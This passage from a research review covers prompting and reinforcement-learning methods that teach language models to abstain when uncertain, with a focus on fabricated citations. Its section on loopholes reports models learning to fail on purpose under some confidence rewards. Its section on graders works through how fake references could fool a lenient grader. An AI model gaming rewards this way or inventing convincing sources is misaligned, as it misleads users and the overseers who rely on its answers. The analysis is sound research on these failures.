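I-CALM greatly improved on the question alone, but the model still answered too often for the payoffs in its prompt. The plain instruction earned the highest score under those payoffs, even though it didn't mention them. Zong and colleagues also made the model guess whenever it had abstained, to see which answers it had withheld. With the plain instruction, the model withheld 53% of the answers that would have been right, compared with only 19% with I-CALM. A user who can easily check a wrong answer would probably prefer I-CALM despite its lower score.

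The plain instruction also affected models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. I-CALM gave more consistent results. Averaged over the three models, it did 28.7% better than the strongest alternative at the same coverage on a measure of how well abstentions single out wrong answers.

Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had more influence than the penalty for a wrong answer. Some of that difference is rational, because with their payoffs, raising the reward by 0.1 moves the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 75%, while raising the penalty by 0.1 moves it only to about 71%. Moon found that raising the reward barely changed abstention, and suggests that both results are consistent with models responding more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much.

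### Large and small models

Large models responded most clearly to a stated threshold, both the four frontier systems in Kalai and colleagues' case study and the models Kumaran and colleagues tested. Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model's confidence predicted whether it abstained and, in one model, helped cause the abstention. Some large models therefore seem to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, even if they apply the wrong threshold.

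Size appeared to help in Moon's experiments too. When the prompt supplied the probability, the larger model responded more to the threshold in all three families Moon compared. Qwen3's score for this response rose from 0.15 with 8 billion parameters to 0.46 with 14 billion, and OLMo 2's rose from 0.01 with 7 billion to 0.25 with 32 billion. But the larger OLMo 2 abstained on 36% to 40% of ordinary questions whatever the threshold. At the 75% threshold it still did better than it would have by always abstaining, so doing well under the rule doesn't prove that a model follows it.

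RiskEval's results are harder to explain by model size alone, since abstention stayed nearly flat even in Gemini 3 Flash. One possible reason is that its prompts gave only the penalty, so models had to work out the threshold, whereas the prompts in the case study stated the threshold. RiskEval also used harder reasoning problems and different models. Testing the same frontier models with both wordings on the same questions would help separate these explanations.

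### Asking a model to be sure of its source

An instruction such as "do not name a source unless you are sure" will probably reduce invented sources, mainly because it lets the model leave a source out. Naboulsi's similar instruction sharply reduced fabricated citations but also removed some good ones. But the instruction doesn't set a dependable threshold. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3 8B responded very differently to the same plain instruction, so what counts as "sure" can evidently vary widely between models.

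Replacing "sure" with "99% sure" may not help, and in a small open model it may change almost nothing. A developer who wants a stricter rule for accusations than for book authors should run the same questions with several thresholds and check that names drop out as the threshold rises and don't come back. Each run should use the full prompt, including any request for brevity. If the model fails this test, the developer can apply the threshold outside the model. For example, they can ask in a new conversation whether the reference exists, then convert the reply into a probability using references that somebody has already checked.

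All of these experiments used factual or reasoning questions, and none asked for a citation. The "I abstain" line had the largest effect on abstention in Moon's study. It allows a model only to answer or abstain, so it could make the model less likely to give a partial reference containing only the details in which it has high confidence.

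## Training models with scoring rules and abstention rewards

A scoring rule in a prompt can only change how a model uses what it has already learned. Developers can also build the rule into training, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several replies to the same question, a program scores each one by comparing it with a stored answer, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Most of the experiments below use GRPO or a close variant, which compares each reply's score with the average for all the replies to that question. If every reply gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

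### What binary rewards do

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Answering "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. On test questions with all the evidence, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But the trained model nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and these confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50).

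Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on these questions because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, which was already too high. On six other datasets, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. For Qwen3-8B, the error on the other datasets rose only from 0.28 to 0.29, and for OLMo 2 it stayed at 0.48. Binary rewards therefore seem to preserve existing overconfidence more than they create new overconfidence.

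Their effect on abstention is clearer. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA3-8B five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question and told it to say "I don't know" when unsure. The reported scores on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, imply that binary training reduced abstention from 36% to less than 0.1%. Per 100 questions, right answers rose from 27 to 49 and wrong answers from 37 to 50. The trained model therefore scores higher only where errors do less harm, with L below about 1.6.

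Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied a related failure, in which a model invents a tool it doesn't have. They gave the model no tools and asked it questions, such as the current time in a particular village, that each required one of 296 tools. Reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks raised the share of replies with an invented tool from 34.8% to 90.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. With the same data and reward but no requirement to reason before acting, the share rose only to 41.4%. Training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, also raised the share.

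Ravikumar attributes the increase to a reward that gives nothing for declining. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because both versions had the same reward. Yin and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning step instead, but the version that reasoned also learned its task much better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the other version, and more successful training of any kind might have had the same side effect. Rewarding the model for declining while keeping the reasoning step would help separate these explanations. For citations, the risk is that a model without a search tool will claim to have looked up a reference.

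### A fixed reward for abstaining

The simplest alternative gives abstention its own score. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right should answer when

$$p - (1-p) > r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

The researchers trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions with four options, adding "I don't know" as a fifth. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

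| Reward r | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

At r = −0.5, the threshold equals the success rate of a blind guess, so neither model could expect to earn more by abstaining than by guessing. At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, and the reward formula helps explain why. The version of Granite trained at r = 0 still answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the 65% threshold for r = 0.3. Behaving the same way at r = 0.3 would have earned about 0.32 points per question, while always abstaining earned 0.30. Abstaining on everything therefore lowered the reward only slightly, although it made the model useless. It is also hard to reverse,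 because once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and GRPO gets no training signal.

Qwen did better, with 82% of its remaining answers right at r = 0.3. But at r = 0 (the same as L = 1), its net score was 29 per 100 questions, down from 38 before training, when it could already abstain. Training seems to have lowered its accuracy. The test set had only about 100 questions, however, so differences of several points could be chance.

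Abstention was harder to teach on mathematics problems without answer options. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of them, even though it was prompted to answer only if certain. With eight replies per question, only about one group of replies in 400 would initially contain an abstention for the algorithm to reinforce. After training at r = −0.25, Granite never abstained and got 66% of the problems right.

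Jha and colleagues next tried teaching the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, using examples with "I don't know" as the target reply. For one version they chose 30% of the examples at random, and for another they chose the questions the model had got wrong. After reinforcement learning at r = −0.5, the first version answered 61% of the problems and got 57% of those right. The second answered 55% and got 39% of those right. The researchers suspect that the second version did worse because it already abstained on about 60% of questions when reinforcement learning began. Both versions were less accurate on the problems they answered than the model that never abstained, which scores higher than either unless L is above about 4.

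A request for a reference is more like these problems than like the medical exam, because it has no list of options and no "I don't know" to select. Most models in the biomedical reference study by Topaz and colleagues never declined. A reward for abstaining can't reinforce a reply the model never gives, so a developer would probably have to teach such models to decline first.

### Rewarding stated confidence

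Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss on the stated confidence q. It therefore favours a guess with honestly stated confidence over abstaining. The table compares the methods on HotpotQA and on six datasets that the model hadn't trained on. The classifier is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

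| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Models trained with RLCR also analyse their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Adding the same analysis to the binary-trained model reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09.

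One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The binary-trained model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model named David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence. Both were wrong, but a reader who saw the confidence scores would have good reason to discard the RLCR model's answer.

The question comes from SimpleQA, where the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.88 for the binary-trained model. RLCR's error was still well above its average of 0.21 on the six unfamiliar datasets. The RLCR model was right 12.1% of the time, so its average confidence could have been as high as 46%. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. On datasets other than HotpotQA, when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same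 question, the confidences for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. For example, such a model might give each of two people a 60% chance of being a book's sole author.

Wu and colleagues derived the same reward by averaging over thresholds, and trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model withheld answers below each threshold. On a set of very hard problems, the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over thresholds, rose by 0.806 for Qwen3-4B and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, Qwen3-4B's ratio more than doubled and GPT-5's rose by about a quarter. A weaker model can score higher than a stronger one because the measure depends on how well a model chooses which answers to withhold.

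They also found an estimate of confidence that performed well and required no extra output from the model. In PPO, an older training algorithm, a second network called the critic learns to predict the reward by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Since the reward is 1 or 0, that error is the Brier loss, so the critic's prediction at the end of a reply estimates the chance that the answer is right.

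### Training with the threshold in the prompt

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct method. They put a random threshold t in each training prompt and penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t). But the model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. They concluded that varying the threshold made the reward too noisy to learn from.

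*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two abstentions and six wrong answers. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a 50% threshold and 9 points at a 90% threshold. But after the division, each abstention counts as +1.73 and each wrong answer as −0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The size matters only in groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

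Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The 9-point penalty then has its full effect, and penalties at very high thresholds can become large enough to destabilise training. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by a power of 1 − t:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer | (1 − t)ᵇ |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ |

The multiplier is the same for all three replies, so answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. During training, b rises from 0 to 1, which keeps the difference between thresholds large at first and reduces the largest penalties later.

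He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions with thresholds of up to 90%. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested. On competition mathematics, a larger model adjusted fairly smoothly to thresholds one percentage point apart, including some above 90% that it hadn't seen in training.

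*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested a similar idea on Qwen3-14B with much less success. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by only about two percentage points, no more than in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold. The study had already left out the division, but it gave 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, which is RLEC's reward with b fixed at 1. A right answer then always earns one point more than a wrong one, so the threshold again makes no difference when every reply in a group is an answer. He and colleagues also found that their model failed to distinguish thresholds with b fixed at 1. However, the Qwen3-14B runs used only 504 questions, which may be too few for any reward to teach the model to follow the threshold.

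RLEC isn't clearly better than asking the model for its confidence and applying a threshold outside the model. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, RLCR with an external threshold scored higher at the smaller model size (0.173 against 0.153), but RLEC scored higher at the larger (0.188 against 0.146). RLCR's confidences were coarser, stated only in steps of 10 percentage points, so no external rule could separate a 95% answer from a 99% one, which is the distinction that matters most for a serious accusation.

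### When training finds the loophole

Under some confidence rewards, a model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence than by making an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to do this, using Qwen2.5-3B and a range of rewards. The fourth column of the table gives the chance of being right below which failing on purpose scores higher. The last three columns give post-training accuracy on HotpotQA, on the hard questions in a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and on the easy problems in DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems.

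| Reward | If right | If wrong | Failing pays below | HotpotQA | Paragraphs removed, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | 0 | Never | 65.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic only | ln q | ln(1 − q) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | Never | 65.0% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 50% | 65.1% | 9.6% | 0% |
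| Correctness and logarithmic | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 65% | 64.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × logarithmic | 1 + 0.19 ln q | 0.19 ln(1 − q) | 1.3% | 65.4% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

The formulas explain most of this pattern. With the Brier or logarithmic score alone, a deliberate failure scores better than any uncertain honest answer, so accuracy collapsed everywhere. With a correctness reward added, the damage depends on how many questions fall below the break-even point. On HotpotQA, where the model was right about two thirds of the time, accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath, where it was right about half the time or less, accuracy collapsed completely under the two exploitable mixtures. The model also gave up more readily on hard questions. With the double Brier loss, accuracy on the version with paragraphs removed fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on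 hard ones.

Reducing the logarithmic term to 0.19, or 1/ln 202, moves the break-even point to about 1.3%. Few questions are that hard, so the model had almost no opportunity to gain by failing.

Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse in a toy task. The model is shown up to five draws from five numbered options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw. The prompt also allows it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0. With a reward combining correctness and the Brier loss, the trained model's accuracy was 34.4%. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier loss, the model answered −1 almost every time and its accuracy was 0%. If a prediction has a 34% chance of being right and the model reports that confidence, it earns an average of about 0.12 points with the Brier loss and −0.30 with the logarithmic score. Answering −1 earns 0 points, so it was the better choice only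 with the logarithmic score.

The formulas alone don't explain these results. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same logarithmic reward on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, and the model didn't collapse. It scored 59.5% on the ordinary test. On similar data, Tan and colleagues' smaller model fell to 20.2% even on easy questions. Training may never find the reply that earns more under the formula, although in the toy task the prompt identified it.

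The Brier-log hybrid avoids this loophole because it gives a model no incentive to fail, but it brought accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems down to 33.1%. A developer can still use the Brier loss alone if it affects only part of the reply. Damani and colleagues started from a model already trained for accuracy and applied the loss only to its uncertainty analysis and stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08.

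### Abstention with retrieved documents

CalibraRL trains models that answer from retrieved passages, which is closer to how a model would cite a source. Its reward depends on c, the average probability the model gives to the words of its answer, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence. A right answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² and a wrong one −1 − 0.5c². A wrong answer loses about 1 point when c is low and up to 1.5 when c is high.

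The reward for abstaining depends on the other replies to the same question. If five of them are answers, an abstention earns 0.48 points when all five are wrong and loses 0.48 when all five are right. Without the confidence terms, answering scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above about 74% in the first case and 26% in the second. This could make abstention more selective than a fixed reward would, because the model loses points by declining questions it can usually answer.

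Zhang and colleagues compared CalibraRL with TruthRL, an earlier method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the scores they reported for LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 37 | 36 | −9 |
| Binary reward | 49 | 50 | 0 | −1 |
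| TruthRL | 34 | 19 | 47 | 14 |
| CalibraRL | 27 | 12 | 61 | 14 |

Both methods with an error penalty did much better than binary training. CalibraRL gave about seven fewer wrong answers and about seven fewer right answers than TruthRL, so it is better only when L is above 1. TruthRL had the higher net score on trivia questions, 49 to 46, but CalibraRL was ahead on all three datasets with Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the benefit seems to come from penalising errors at all, since removing either of CalibraRL's refinements lowered the average share of answers that were right by less than two percentage points.

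CalibraRL checks the model's answer but not the passage that supports it. A model that ignored the documents and answered correctly from memory would get the same reward as one that found the answer in them. The method therefore trains the model to decide whether to answer, but not to cite the right document.

### From short questions to references

None of these training papers tests whether abstention learned on short questions changes how often a model invents a reference, misattributes a quotation or falsely accuses somebody. Their results on unfamiliar datasets give some indication, but they are mixed.

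He and colleagues trained on mathematics and HotpotQA, then tested on two benchmarks of mostly obscure facts. At each threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. The final score is the average over ten thresholds, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Training (30-billion-parameter model) | HotpotQA | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 0.222 | −0.198 | −0.309 |
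| RLCR with an external threshold | 0.218 | −0.173 | −0.311 |
| RLEC | 0.258 | −0.015 | −0.132 |

RLEC removed most of the loss on AA-Omniscience and more than half of it on SimpleQA Verified, so some of the training carried over, but the model would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question. When forced to answer, it got only 8.3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions right, and it still didn't abstain often enough.

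Smaller changes of subject can also lower performance. A version of LLaMA3-8B that Zhang and colleagues trained on trivia had a net score of 10 on Natural Questions, compared with 14 for one trained on that dataset, and −1 on HotpotQA, compared with 5. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the most successful method was a separate selector trained to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answer was right. On trivia, it let through 31% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. On Natural Questions, it let through 9.5%, of which 43% were wrong, and scored slightly below always abstaining. A selector trained on famous papers could also fail on obscure ones.

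The most encouraging result comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a model on mathematics and found that its calibration error on SimpleQA was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model that is rarely right can be well calibrated just by always stating low confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier that had a calibration error of 0.06 on SimpleQA, where 12% of the answers were right, but 0.37 on TriviaQA, where 62% were. It had apparently learned to give low estimates, which suited SimpleQA but not TriviaQA.

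References may be harder still, for two reasons. In the small open model Naboulsi studied, a probe for general falsehood detected fabricated citations no better than chance. If a model's internal signals for the two differ, it could learn to act on its doubts about trivia without learning to act on its doubts about references. Training on short questions also allows only an answer or "I don't know", so it might lead a model to withhold a whole reference when it could have given the title.

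Habits learned in one task can spread to others, as when training on school mathematics increased the invention of tools. A habit of abstaining might also spread to references. If the model still couldn't tell real references from invented ones, it would omit the same proportion of each. A researcher could test this by counting the real and fabricated references a model gives before and after training on trivia.

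Serious accusations might call for a threshold of 99%, which is higher than RLEC used in training (up to 90%) or testing (up to 95%). At 99%, an unscaled wrong answer would lose 99 points, and a few such errors could outweigh everything else in a batch. With RLEC's full scaling, a right answer would earn only 0.01 points, so a model would give up almost nothing by never naming anybody. Training at this threshold could easily produce a model that always abstains, which some developers might accept for accusations but not for anything else.

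### Graders that cannot check a source

All of these methods need a grader that knows the right answer. For references, the grader might be a person or a language model that judges whether a citation looks right. Suppose it accepts every real reference but also accepts a fake one with probability a. With an error penalty of L and the usual threshold t = L/(1 + L), naming the reference beats abstaining when

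$$p + (1-p)\,[a - L(1-a)] > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{t-a}{1-a}.$$

With a penalty of L = 4, the threshold should be 80%. If the grader accepts half of the fakes, the threshold falls to 60%. If it accepts 80% of them, the threshold falls to zero, and even a reference with no chance of being real earns as much on average as an abstention. A higher penalty helps. At L = 99, the threshold is still 98% when the grader accepts half of the fakes. But the share of fakes the grader accepts won't stay fixed during training, because convincing fakes earn more than those that fail and so become more common.

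Rewarding stated confidence doesn't solve the problem of a grader that accepts fake references. The model learns to predict whether the grader will accept a reference, which happens with probability p + a(1 − p), where p is the chance that the reference is real and a is the chance that the grader accepts a fake. If p is 10% and a is 80%, the model earns the most by stating 82% confidence, which matches how often the grader accepts such references but is far above the chance that they are real.

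A grader that is too strict creates the opposite incentive, to abstain even when the answer would be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* marked answers by exact matching, and a later review of 150 replies found 40 right answers marked wrong and no wrong answers marked right. The researchers sampled separately from groups defined by the automatic mark and the filters' decisions, so these counts don't give an overall error rate. If a grader rejected one right answer in five, a model that was always right would be marked right only 80% of the time, and under an 85% threshold it would score best by abstaining on every question. A grader that checked references against an incomplete database would discourage models from naming the works missing from it, which are likely to be obscure.

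Looking up each reference would catch most invented papers, but the grader would also have to check that the paper supports the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a language model to judge citations during training, but neither it nor any of the other methods described here measures how often its grader accepts an invented source. The prediction that such a grader would increase convincing fakes is therefore based on the arithmetic, with some indirect support from Naboulsi's automatic judge, which mostly rewarded replies for having more citations.
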